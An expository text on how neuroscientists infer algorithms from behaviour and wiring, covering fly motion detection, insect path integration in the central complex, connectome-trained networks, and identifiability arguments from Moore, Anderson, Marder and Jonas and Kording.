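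The time difference between Tm3 and Mi1 was also too small to explain why T4 cells respond best at about 1 Hz. Mi1 responds only about 15 milliseconds later than Tm3, but the simple formula requires a time constant of about 160 milliseconds to produce that best frequency. Mi9 and Mi4, which contact the two ends of the T4 dendrite, are slower and fit the delayed inputs of the three-part model better.

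The positions suggest that Mi9 provides the enhancement, Mi4 the suppression, and Mi1 and Tm3 the direct input. But Mi9 did not look like an enhancing cell. Light reduces its activity, and if its glutamate inhibits T4, a bright edge at the tips of the dendrites would only remove some inhibition from T4, not excite it.

### How one neuron multiplies

Borst (2018), in *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision*, showed that removing inhibition could account for the enhancement. A synapse opens channels in the cell's membrane, and each kind of channel pulls the voltage towards its own level. The strength of the pull depends on the conductance, or how easily current flows through the channels. Let the excitatory and inhibitory conductances be g_e and g_i, measured relative to the membrane's constant leak. If excitation pulls towards 50 millivolts above the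 leak's own level and inhibition towards 10 millivolts below it, the cell's voltage is

V = (50g_e − 10g_i) / (1 + g_e + g_i)

In darkness Mi9 is active, so let g_i be 1 and g_e be 0. Light at the tips turns off the inhibition, and light in the middle sets g_e to 1:

| Stimulus | g_e | g_i | V (mV) | Change from darkness (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Light at the tips only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
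| Light in the middle only | 1 | 1 | 13.3 | 18.3 |
| Light at the tips, then the middle | 1 | 0 | 25 | 30 |

The combined change of 30 millivolts is larger than the sum of the separate changes, 23.3 millivolts. Inhibition makes the membrane leakier, so the same excitation has more effect when inhibition stops. Two excitatory inputs cannot exceed the sum of their separate effects in a passive membrane. Each would raise the voltage by 25 millivolts alone, but together they would raise it by only 33.3.

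The same equation also produces suppression. If Mi4 adds another unit of inhibition while Mi9 is still active, g_i is 2, and excitation brings the voltage to only 7.5 millivolts. With these two effects, the cell can approximate multiplication and division without voltage-gated channels.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, using electrodes to record from T4 cells and the five types of input cell in the table of connections. When the centre of a cell's receptive field became brighter, the voltage fell in Mi9 and rose in the other four types. Puffing glutamate onto the dendrites of T4 cells lowered their voltage by about 3.7 millivolts and their electrical resistance by about 25%, which shows that glutamate inhibits T4, as the explanation requires.

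They then moved bright edges across the receptive field while varying the current they injected through the electrode, to measure the cell's resistance throughout the response. When an edge moved in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147% of its initial value just before the voltage peaked, when inhibition has stopped and excitation is arriving. Neither bright edges moving the other way nor dark edges produced this rise.

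Groschner and colleagues also reduced the amount of GluClα, the channel through which glutamate inhibits T4 cells. With less of this channel, the cells' resistance was already high in darkness and no longer rose when an edge passed. The cells were also less selective, responding to edges 60 degrees away from the preferred direction at about 90% of their best response, compared with about 73% in normal cells. Their best response was smaller too, at 13.6 millivolts instead of 18.1.

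Flies with less of this channel in their T4 and T5 cells turned too strongly when bright edges moved around them, but normally when dark edges did. When normal flies could control the position of a dark bar on a display, they tended to keep it in front of them, whereas these flies did no better than chance. The genetic change affected both cell types, but T5 has the channel only at its output end. Since the turning error appeared only with bright edges, it probably came from the dendrites of T4.

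When given the measured voltages of the five input types, a simulated T4 cell closely reproduced the real responses to bright and dark edges. This is weaker evidence than the genetic experiment, because Groschner and colleagues fitted the synapses' strengths and thresholds to the responses and left out about 15% of the dendrite's inputs. The measurements of resistance and the effect of removing the channel do not depend on that fit.

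### A dispute over enhancement

Gruntman, Romani and Reiser reached a different conclusion by studying T5 cells in *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* (2019). They recorded the voltage of 17 cells with electrodes while flashing dark bars at different positions. Flashes in the centre of the receptive field, and on the side where motion in the cell's preferred direction enters, quickly excited the cells. Flashes on the opposite side excited them too, but also caused a slower inhibition that outlasted the flash.

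Gruntman and colleagues next presented pairs of bars in both orders, as Haag and colleagues had done with spots. On the side where preferred motion enters, the order made no difference. On the other side, the cells' response to the null sequence was weaker than the sum of their responses to each bar alone. They tried bars 4.5 and 9 degrees wide and flashes of 40 and 160 milliseconds, and never found enhancement.

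They also built a model of each cell with fast excitation and slower inhibition, with the inhibition offset towards the side where preferred motion leaves the receptive field. They fitted it only to the cell's responses to stationary flashes of bars 4.5 degrees wide, so predicting responses to motion was a demanding test. The model predicted the cell's responses to moving bars of three widths and to moving gratings, and it did not need enhancement to do so. If the real cells had some enhancement that the model lacked, it should have consistently underestimated their responses to preferred motion, but it did not.

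The model relies on local inhibition of T5, but the four main types of columnar input to T5 all release acetylcholine, so none of them is an obvious source. Gruntman and colleagues tested whether a loss of excitation could replace the inhibition, but that version predicted much less direction selectivity than they had recorded, because an input can remove only the excitation already present, a limit that doesn't apply to added inhibition. They concluded that T5 very probably receives local inhibition that nobody had yet identified, perhaps from CT1.

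Gruntman and colleagues suggested that calcium recordings had misled earlier researchers. Calcium does not rise in proportion to voltage, so an indicator could show enhancement that is absent from the voltage. They also argued that the older algorithms were "under constrained", because researchers had derived them from behaviour and from neurons later in the pathway. Their own earlier recordings from T4 cells had likewise shown fast excitation and offset inhibition, which they considered incompatible with the correlation detector.

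Other researchers have proposed that T4 and T5 cells simply add their inputs, and that a later nonlinear step produces the selectivity. Adding can make the voltage swing more widely for motion in one direction, even though its average stays the same. A step that passes on only the peaks would then give a higher average output for that direction. *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* treats linear computation as established and investigates how the circuit implements it. Gruntman and colleagues disagree, because in their recordings the voltage was consistently lower than simple addition predicts.

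Groschner and colleagues later measured voltage and resistance directly, which weakens the calcium explanation for T4. Comparing tuning curves with and without GluClα, they concluded that the channel mainly weakens responses to other directions, rather than strengthening the response to preferred motion. This complicates the older account of enhancement, because what looks like enhancement in a two-flash test may be the brief removal of constant inhibition.

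T5 may differ, since it lacks GluClα on its dendrites, but Haag and colleagues reported enhancement in T5 as well. They found enhancement with 8-degree spots and Gruntman and colleagues found none with 9-degree bars, so stimulus size does not explain the disagreement. Timing might, because the flashes Haag and colleagues used were about three times as long as the longest that Gruntman and colleagues used. The difference between calcium and voltage might also matter. A review of the fly's visual system, *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior*, says that both mechanisms may contribute. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, a simulated T4 cell owes its selectivity mainly to the timing of inhibition from Mi4, a result that favours suppression.

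### What survived of the behavioural model

The fly's circuit contains the essential parts of the correlation detector. It compares neighbouring points, delays some of the signals and combines them nonlinearly. It also subtracts signals for opposite directions, but only after T4 and T5. T4 and T5 cells excite the tangential cells that share their preferred direction. They also excite LPi cells, which inhibit tangential cells with the opposite preference. Blocking T4 and T5 removes both the excitation and the inhibition of tangential cells, so the inhibition does not come from a separate set of detectors.

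The main changes to the model come before the subtraction. The original detector multiplies two signed signals, while the fly processes brightening and darkening separately and adds suppression to each detector. In T4 neurons, the apparent multiplication depends on removing inhibition, which no one could have inferred from a beetle's turning behaviour.

Simulations by Haag and colleagues show why even the suppression was hard to infer from behaviour. They compared their three-input model with two simpler versions, one with only enhancement and one with only suppression. In both simpler versions, T4 cells responded strongly to null motion as well as to preferred motion. After the subtraction, however, the simulated tangential cells behaved much the same in all three. Researchers had correctly inferred the subtraction from behaviour and the tangential cells, but the subtraction made it hard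 to tell how selective the earlier cells were.

Making T4 more selective still helps because neurons are noisy. Suppose two opposite detectors output 100 and 90, each with an independent error of 5%. Their difference is 10, with a typical error of about 6.7. If suppression reduces the outputs to 11 and 1, the difference is still 10, but the error is only about 0.55. Subtraction is also still necessary. When researchers blocked the LPi cells, tangential cells became less selective for the overall patterns of image motion that a fly's own movements produce.

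More recent work has found influences on direction selectivity that neither classical detector includes. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* (2025) traces the preferred directions of T4 cells to the hexagonal arrangement of the eye's facets. These directions change gradually across the eye, so "upward" and "front-to-back" are only approximate labels.

The classical detectors also pass signals only inwards from the eye. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* reports that silencing either C2 or C3, inhibitory cells that carry signals back towards the eye, made T4 less selective for the direction of bright bars, and that silencing both had a larger effect. Silencing C2 also made T5 less selective for the direction of dark bars, but silencing C3 alone had no significant effect on T5. C3 contacts T4 directly, so its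 effect on T4 may not come entirely from feedback. C2 is not among the eight main inputs to T4, so a researcher who looked only at T4's own synapses would have had no reason to test it.

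## Starting from the wiring: how flies and bees keep track of direction

In electric fish and in insect motion vision, researchers first derived a rule from behaviour and then searched for the neurons that carry it out. Work on the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain, has followed something closer to the reverse order. The neurons there form orderly rows of columns, with connections between columns at regular offsets, and researchers have tried to work out what such wiring could compute. Their answers concern how an insect keeps track of its direction of travel and finds its way home.

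### Finding the way home without landmarks

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages on North African salt pans that have almost no landmarks. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* puts its excursions at up to 1,200 metres. However winding the outward route, the ant returns to its nest in a nearly straight line. It does this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of its own movements. If it walks a distance d₁ in direction θ₁, then d₂ in direction θ₂, and so on, its position relative to the nest is

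north = d₁ cos θ₁ + d₂ cos θ₂ + …

east = d₁ sin θ₁ + d₂ sin θ₂ + …

with directions measured clockwise from north. The home vector is the same pair of numbers with the signs reversed. An ant that walks 3 metres north and 4 metres east ends up 5 metres from the nest, at 53° from north, so it has to walk 5 metres at 233° to get back.

The ant judges direction mainly by the sun and the polarised light of the sky, and distance largely by its strides. When researchers glued pig bristles to the legs of ants that had walked 10 metres to a feeder, the ants took longer strides on the way home and searched for the nest about 15 metres from the feeder.

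The running total can override the sight and smell of the nest. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that when an experimenter carries an ant from a food site to its own nest entrance, the ant does not go in but runs away in the direction that would have led home from the food. The total returns to zero only once the ant is inside the nest.

Voegeli and colleagues also tested whether ants can combine two stored vectors. They trained ants in channels whose walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible. Feeder A was 4.5 metres from the nest, and feeder B was 5.7 metres away in a direction 45° from A. Subtracting the vector to A from the vector to B gives a route from A to B of about 4.1 metres, roughly at right angles to the first channel. The experimenters then removed feeder A and opened a new channel along that route. Of 60 ants,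 40 made their first U-turn on B's side of the starting point, whereas ants trained only on A split almost evenly, 8 to the left and 9 to the right. A narrow view of the sky distorts the ants' compass by an amount that depends on the time of day, and the searches shifted as expected from this distortion, which is hard to explain unless the ants were using vectors.

How the ants do the sum is less clear. Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, manipulated the ants' outward routes and concluded from their errors that the ants only approximate vector addition. But an exact procedure can also give systematic errors if the memory it works on is imperfect. If the ant in the earlier example adds correctly but has lost a tenth of the northward leg from memory by the time it turns for home, it will place itself at 56° from north instead of 53°.

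### A vector as a wave of activity

A row of neurons can add vectors exactly if each neuron has its own preferred direction α and the activity across the row forms a cosine wave:

r(α) = L cos(α − θ)

The position of the peak, or phase, gives the vector's direction θ, and the height of the wave gives its length L. Adding two such waves neuron by neuron produces a third wave with the same wavelength:

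L₁ cos(α − θ₁) + L₂ cos(α − θ₂) = L cos(α − θ)

Here L and θ are the length and direction of the sum of the two vectors. Eight neurons with preferred directions 45° apart can represent the ant's walk:

| Preferred direction | 3 m north | 4 m east | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 45° | 2.12 | 2.83 | 4.95 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 135° | −2.12 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 180° | −3.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
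| 225° | −2.12 | −2.83 | −4.95 |
| 270° | 0.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| 315° | 2.12 | −2.83 | −0.71 |

The last column is a cosine wave with a height of 5 and a peak at 53°, between the neurons for 45° and 90°. Real neurons can't fire at negative rates, but adding a constant background to every neuron solves this without changing the phase or the height.

### A circuit proposed for the bee

Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, proposed that the central complex uses waves of this kind to store the way home. They recorded from single neurons in bees and found that signals from compass neurons, which respond to polarised light, converge there with signals from neurons that respond to optic flow, the motion of the image across the eyes as the bee travels. With an electron microscope they identified cells that could hold a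 running total of the bee's movement. They then modelled a complete circuit for path integration and steering, and suggested an identified type of neuron for every step.

In the model, compass cells represent the bee's heading along eight directions 45° apart. According to *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation*, a population called CPU4 accumulates the speed signal, modulated by the heading. This produces a wave across two sets of eight columns, with its phase storing the direction of home and its height storing the distance.

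A flying bee often drifts sideways, so its heading alone does not show which way it is travelling. *Parallel motion vision pathways in the brain of a tropical bee* describes four optic-flow neurons whose preferred directions of travel lie 45° to either side of the body axis, two facing forwards and two backwards. Together they can register movement in any horizontal direction. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested these neurons with enough different patterns to show that they encode speed rather than temporal frequency. If they encode temporal frequency, as correlation detectors do, the bee would misjudge distances when it flew over ground with a finer or coarser texture.

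The recordings established that the inputs exist, but Stone and colleagues inferred the memory from anatomy. Simulations show that such a memory would work. *I2Bot*, a tool for simulating insects, uses an adapted version of the model to guide artificial ants home. Other designs would work too, and *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* distinguishes models that store the home vector as independent components, as this one does, from models that store it as a single vector. Some behavioural evidence favours components. *The role of learning-walk related multisensory experience in rewiring visual circuits* cites a study in which researchers cooled ants holding a full home vector in memory, then compared the ants' paths home with simulations. The researchers concluded that the ants most likely store the vector as coordinates along fixed axes, with more axes than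 they need.

### Four vectors in the fly

Researchers can test the addition itself better in the fruit fly, because they can identify and manipulate the cells involved. Compass neurons called EPG cells, in the fly's central complex, form a "bump" of activity that shifts as the fly turns and tracks its heading relative to its surroundings. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, found a separate bump that tracks the direction in which the fly is travelling, whichever way it is facing. This bump is carried by hΔB cells in a part of the central complex called the fan-shaped body.

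Lyu and colleagues tethered flies inside a cylinder of lights and imaged both sets of cells during flight. A bright dot, simulating a distant sun, moved as the fly tried to turn, while a field of dimmer dots streamed past as if the fly were travelling forwards, backwards or sideways. The gap between the two bumps matched the simulated direction of travel relative to the fly's body. If the EPG bump gives the heading, as researchers generally assume, the hΔB bump gives the heading plus this angle, which is the direction of travel in the outside world.

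Four populations of neurons supply the hΔB cells. They are the PFNd and PFNv cells on the left and right sides of the brain, and each population carries a wave that represents one vector. Suppose a fly faces 30° from north and drifts directly to its right, so that it travels towards 120°. For simplicity, let the height of each wave be 1 plus the cosine of the angle between that population's direction and the direction of travel:

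| Population | Direction relative to the body | Direction in the world | Height of wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFNd, left | 45° left of forwards | 345° | 0.29 |
| PFNd, right | 45° right of forwards | 75° | 1.71 |
| PFNv, left | 135° right of forwards | 165° | 1.71 |
| PFNv, right | 135° left of forwards | 255° | 0.29 |

The vectors at 345° and 165° point in opposite directions, so they combine into a vector of length 1.42 at 165°. Those at 75° and 255° combine in the same way into a vector of length 1.42 at 75°. The constant 1 in each height cancels out when opposite vectors are combined. The two resulting vectors are equally long and at right angles, so their sum has a length of about 2 and points to 120°, as it should.

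Two axes would be enough if each could carry both positive and negative values. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains that these neurons signal to the next cells only when their voltage rises, so each population can represent only one direction along its axis and the circuit needs four populations. The paper also reports that calcium spikes make it possible to invert a vector. A map of synapses would not show whether a cell can use calcium spikes this way.

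### What the wiring suggested and what experiments added

The angles in the table came from anatomy. PFN cells send their axons to columns displaced by about an eighth of the fan-shaped body's width, which corresponds to 45°. PFNv cells contact the input ends of hΔB cells, whose output ends lie half the width away, and this adds 180°. PFNd cells contact both ends of the hΔB cells, so Lyu and colleagues had to assume that the contacts at the output end, which are more numerous, have the greater effect.

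Lyu and colleagues measured the waves because anatomy could not show what they represent. All four followed the heading, and each was tallest when the optic flow simulated travel along that population's axis. The height of the EPG waves hardly changed. Adding the four measured waves at the anatomical angles, with equal weights and no adjustable parameters, gave a position close to that measured for the hΔB bump. Weighting the waves by number of synapses also gave a close match, so the result does not depend on knowing the exact synapse counts.

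A match like this is only a correlation, and Lyu and colleagues then changed the vectors one group at a time. When they blocked the output of EPG cells, a bump remained, but it no longer followed the visual cue. Inhibiting the backward-pointing PFNv cells brought the travelling-direction signal closer to the heading. Exciting those cells, by silencing an input that probably inhibits them, moved the signal to about 180° from the heading. An intervention meant to inhibit the forward-pointing PFNd cells had the same effect.

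These results show that the four populations influence the signal in the predicted directions. They test the exact arithmetic less strongly, because many ways of combining the vectors would reverse the signal when the backward-pointing ones dominate. For technical reasons, Lyu and colleagues measured the signal in PFR cells, which receive most of their input from hΔB cells but also have many other inputs. They also had to exclude about 70% of the flies in the last three experiments because the animals flew poorly. A parallel study, *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space* (Lu, Behbahani, Hamburg and colleagues, 2022), supports the account. It also found that the conversion from body to world coordinates takes place in the fan-shaped body and involves PFNd and PFNv cells.

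Theorists had proposed adding vectors with sinusoidal patterns of activity by the early 1990s, long before anyone had a connectome of the fly's central complex, so researchers who examined its columns could compare them with an existing scheme and did not have to infer the algorithm from the wiring alone. The fly experiments do not confirm the whole bee model. The hΔB wave grows with speed mainly when the fly travels forwards, so it is an incomplete record of the fly's movement, and Lyu and colleagues did not identify cells that add up this signal over time.

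### Steering towards a goal

An insect that knows its heading still has to decide which way to turn. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identified fly neurons that represent the direction the fly intends to go. Flies walking on an air-cushioned ball hold a straight course for hundreds of body lengths, at an apparently arbitrary angle to a bright bar. When the experimenters abruptly moved the bar by 90°, the EPG bump moved too, but a bump in the FC2 neurons stayed where it was. They analysed trials in which the fly turned back to its old course, because only in those trials could they assume that its goal had not changed.

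Mussells Pires and colleagues next used a laser to activate FC2 cells at two places about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. If the position of FC2 activity encodes the goal, the flies should adopt two courses about 180° apart. The average difference was 166°. FC2 activity thus guides the fly's course as well as reflecting it.

Both the heading and the goal signals reach PFL3 cells, whose outputs on the two sides of the brain influence turning. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* describes how these cells could compare the signals. The left and right PFL3 populations hold copies of the heading H shifted by equal amounts s in opposite directions. Each population measures how well its copy matches the goal G, and the difference between the two results drives the turn. If the cosine of the angle between them stands for the quality of the match,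 then

turn = cos(G − H − s) − cos(G − H + s) = 2 sin s sin(G − H)

The result is positive when the goal is to the right and negative when it is to the left. But in this simple version, an error of 150° produces no more turning than an error of 30°. The same paper reports an unexpected role for a related group, the PFL2 cells, which adjust how strongly the fly responds to an error, so that it can turn vigorously when the error is large without overshooting when the error is small.

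Models had predicted much of this, and the recordings largely confirmed their predictions. Mussells Pires and colleagues also disrupted transmission from some PFL3 cells, which made flies worse at holding an arbitrary course in a memory task by about as much as the team's model predicted.

Researchers have since extended the scheme from a single direction to remembered places. In the model from *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (Goulard, Heinze and Webb, 2023), path integration turns a goal direction into a goal location, which helps the simulated insect approach a target it senses only intermittently. Patel, Roberts and colleagues found in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (2024) that walking bumblebees can store several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. Nobody knows where the bee keeps these memories.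 *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* proposes that the branches of some cells could link the central complex to another memory centre, but this is a guess based on the cells' shape, and their function is unknown.

### Copying the wiring and training the rest

Wiring rarely translates into angles as neatly as it does in the central complex. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a more general method and applies it to the motion circuit that contains T4 and T5 cells. The artificial network has the measured connections among 64 cell types, repeated over 721 columns, for a total of 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Cells of the same type shared a time constant and a resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types shared a strength per synapse. The researchers set the remaining 734 unknown parameters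 by training the network to estimate motion in video sequences, without using any recordings of neural activity.

A small decoder estimated motion from the network's activity. The decoder received only the current activity, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the copied circuit had to compare signals over time.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten most accurate with published recordings. The median prediction of those ten was correct for all 32 cell types known to prefer either brightening or darkening, while the best single version got 30 right. The networks also predicted that T4 and T5 cells are selective for the direction of motion and that the cells that give them input are not.

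Further comparisons show how much of this came from the wiring. Networks with the full connectome but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted preferences for brightening or darkening accurately, but predicted direction selectivity poorly. Networks that were trained but given only a list of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly. An anatomist might still be misled by inspecting only a cell's own inputs, even in detail. Direction selectivity requires uneven input from several columns, and 19 cell types seem to have it, yet the trained networks predicted that only 12 are selective. They also predicted that TmY3 cells detect motion independently of T4 and T5, which experimenters can check.

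A connectome thus does not contain the neurons' time constants, their resting voltages or the strength of individual synapses. The researchers took the sign of each connection from separate data on transmitters and receptors, and they left out influences such as neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond. Training did not determine the unknown values either, since the 50 trained versions performed similarly with different values.

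The method also depends on choosing the right task, which was easy here after decades of research on fly motion vision. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Seung argues from connectivity that six cell types in the same part of the brain serve a different purpose, the perception of form. A network trained only to estimate motion would probably not reveal that.

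The same wiring diagram can support opposing conclusions about how activity spreads. Analyses of the fly connectome as a graph find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals travel easily throughout the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead models the dynamics and finds small groups of neurons that work largely independently, so that stimulating one group has little effect outside it. According to the paper, experimenters will have to perturb neurons to find out how far signals actually spread.

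## How far the data can settle which algorithm is used

Behavioural experiments on *Eigenmannia* ruled out a comparison with the pacemaker, but they did not show whether the fish multiplies amplitude by timing or uses one to gate the other. In flies, experiments with moving stripes could not distinguish a detector that enhances from one that suppresses. An explanation is identifiable if the available data distinguish it from the other candidates. Sometimes a better experiment can do this, as pairs of flashes did in the fly, but in other cases no experiment of the same kind could.

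### Machines that behave alike

In 1956 Edward F. Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about an unknown machine from its inputs and outputs alone. He considered finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states and whose next state depends on the current state and the latest input. Moore proved that no finite series of observations can identify such a machine among all possible ones.

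A lamp with one button that turns it on and off might have a mechanism with two alternating states, or one with four states that follow each other in a ring, with the lamp on in the second and fourth. No series of presses can distinguish these mechanisms, because the extra states don't change when the lamp is on. Another mechanism might alternate for the first thousand presses and then leave the lamp on permanently. Enough presses would reveal this one, but an experimenter who stopped at 999 would miss it.

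A limit on the machine's size removes the second difficulty. If two machines have at most n states each and ever respond differently, some series of no more than 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. Someone who knew that the lamp's mechanism had at most ten states could therefore stop after 19 presses, because any candidate that had matched the lamp until then would always match it. The presses would still not distinguish the two-state mechanism from the four-state one. No known limit for a brain is low enough to be useful, so biologists have to rely on simplicity and on what they know about neurons.

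### Changing the representation and the process together

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they argued about mental images. Some thought a person who imagines a scene uses something like a picture, with information laid out in space. Others thought the mind stores propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle this, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

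The proof is short. Suppose a model encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation by a process E, transforms it by a process T, and decodes the result into a response by a process D. The response is D(T(E(S))). Let f convert each representation in this model into a different kind of representation, and let f⁻¹ convert it back. A second model can then use these processes:

E*(S) = f(E(S))

T*(I) = f(T(f⁻¹(I)))

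D*(I) = D(f⁻¹(I))

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S))), and the two models always give the same response. The conversion must be computable in both directions and give different representations in the first model different counterparts in the second. The models go through corresponding steps, so they can also have the same response times if the second performs each step as quickly as the first.

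Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, the mind represents the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a grid already in memory. In a propositional model, the mind lists the letter's lines, their lengths, the angles between them and the orientation of the whole letter, and each step changes only that orientation. If a step covers 10° and takes 25 milliseconds, a letter tilted by 120° takes 300 milliseconds to turn upright in either model. Response times that increase with tilt are therefore compatible with both models.

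The general formula for T* suggests a clumsy process that converts the list into a grid, rotates the grid and converts it back. Here, changing one number gives the same result. Such shortcuts matter because without them a mimic may be too slow to be plausible. Neurons take milliseconds to respond, so a model that must complete ten thousand successive steps in half a second is not a serious candidate.

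Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He alleged five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of competing theories. This objection is strong because real competitors often keep different information. A description that records only that a lamp is to the left of a table cannot be converted back into a picture showing the distance between them, so an experiment about distances could tell the two models apart. A defender of descriptions could add the distance, but that would be a new model. The theorem guarantees that some model with another representation will match the data, but not that an existing rival will.

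Anderson accepted that behaviour can refute models. An experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its equivalents, so he thought it more useful to build a complete model that fitted the data than to prove that it was the only one. He also considered choosing between models by parsimony or efficiency, but parsimony favours a single propositional code, because one set of laws can cover both words and pictures, while efficiency favours separate codes. Similarly, the designers of INTERLISP, a programming language, added arrays and strings to the lists of the original LISP because lists alone were too slow for some work.

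Anderson thought that if every step in one model corresponds to a step in the other, the difference between the models need not matter at a useful level of abstraction. It does matter in Marr's scheme, because the representation is part of the algorithm. It also matters to neuroscientists, who would look for different brain activity if the mind rotated a grid than if it changed a single angle.

### What timing, errors and artificial stimuli can exclude

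Most competing procedures differ somewhere in the behaviour they produce, and measuring timing can distinguish some of them. For example, three procedures for checking whether a name is on a list all give the same answers. The first compares the name with each entry in turn. The second makes all the comparisons at once, each at full speed. The third also makes them all at once, but shares a fixed capacity among the comparisons still in progress.

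Suppose a comparison at full speed takes 40 milliseconds on average, and that its chance of finishing in the next instant does not depend on how long it has already taken. If the name is absent, all the comparisons have to finish before the answer is certain. The average times are then:

| Procedure | 1 entry | 4 entries | 8 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 40 ms | 160 ms | 320 ms |
| All at once, full speed | 40 ms | 83 ms | 109 ms |
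| All at once, shared capacity | 40 ms | 160 ms | 320 ms |

An experimenter can rule out full-speed comparison by using longer lists, but response times cannot distinguish comparing entries one at a time from comparing them simultaneously with a shared capacity. When four comparisons share the capacity, each runs at a quarter of full speed, so the first finishes after 40 milliseconds on average. The other three then share the capacity, and the next finishes an average of 40 milliseconds later. The average and the whole spread of response times are the same as for comparing one entry at a time.

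Errors can help show which algorithm is used. If the experimenter demands an answer after 100 milliseconds, a procedure that starts at the top of the list will miss names near the bottom more often. A procedure that checks all the names at once, with equal capacity for each, will miss names in every position equally often, and so will one that checks them one at a time in random order. Equal misses across positions would therefore rule out only the search in a fixed order.

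The best experiment is one for which the remaining candidate rules predict different results. Artificial stimuli are useful because competing rules often predict the same behaviour in every situation an animal normally meets. Heiligenberg's group presented combinations of amplitude and timing that no neighbouring fish could produce, and so excluded rules based on amplitude alone. Interventions can also separate two things that normally go together. Curare, for example, separated the activity of the fish's pacemaker from the signal at its skin.

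But an experiment chosen in this way tests only the candidates someone has thought of. Before researchers knew about the fly's Mi9 cells, they had little reason to test whether removing inhibition could approximate multiplication. An unusual stimulus may also change which procedure the animal uses. *Eigenmannia* seems able to find the sign of Df from the shape of the wave when the usual differences between areas of skin are missing, so an experiment that removes those differences may reveal a method the fish rarely needs.

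### Similar activity from different circuits

Recordings from inside the brain can distinguish between algorithms that produce the same behaviour. Anderson agreed that observing a representation directly would settle the matter, but he doubted that physiologists could do it. Evidence that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks, for example, does not show that it stores pictures, because it might instead store propositions about what a person has seen, or hold the processes that spatial tasks require. The recordings from electric fish and flies are much more direct, because they show what particular cells respond to, but knowing a circuit's activity is not always enough to explain how the circuit produces it.

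The pyloric network, a small circuit of neurons in crabs and lobsters, illustrates the difficulty. It drives stomach muscles in a repeating rhythm, with three groups of neurons firing bursts one after another. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the network, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the neurons. Very different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable activity.

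The different versions can arise because a change in one part of a circuit can compensate for a change in another. Suppose, as a simplification, that a normal rhythm requires the strengths of two parts to have a product of 12. One animal could have strengths of 2 and 6, and another 6 and 2. A researcher who measured the first strength in some animals and the second in others would find an average of 4 for each. The product of these averages is 16, so a model built from them would not produce the normal rhythm, even though every animal does. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to measure as many properties as possible in the same animal.

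The result of Prinz and colleagues shows that recordings of the rhythm cannot determine the values that produce it, much as training the connectome-based model of the fly's visual system produced 50 networks that performed similarly with different values. It also means that two animals can have substantially different circuits that do the same thing. It does not show that the versions use different algorithms, because they contain the same three cells, which fire in the same order.

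Disturbing the circuits can reveal more, because circuits that look alike under normal conditions may fail under different disturbances. Marr gave the same reason for pushing an algorithm to its limits, but here the differences are in the hardware. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* generated 100 sets of parameter values that gave similar output in a modified version of the model, then tested how well each set tolerated changes.

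### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether neuroscientists simply need more data. They studied the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor used in early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced its wiring, which helped make possible a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording ran the simulation while the processor started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as behaviours.

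Engineers know how the processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains one-bit adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether popular methods from neuroscience would lead to this description.

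| Method | What they found | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as clocked transistors and inverters | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,560 removals stopped all three games and 1,565 had no effect; some stopped only one game | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors had strong preferences | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
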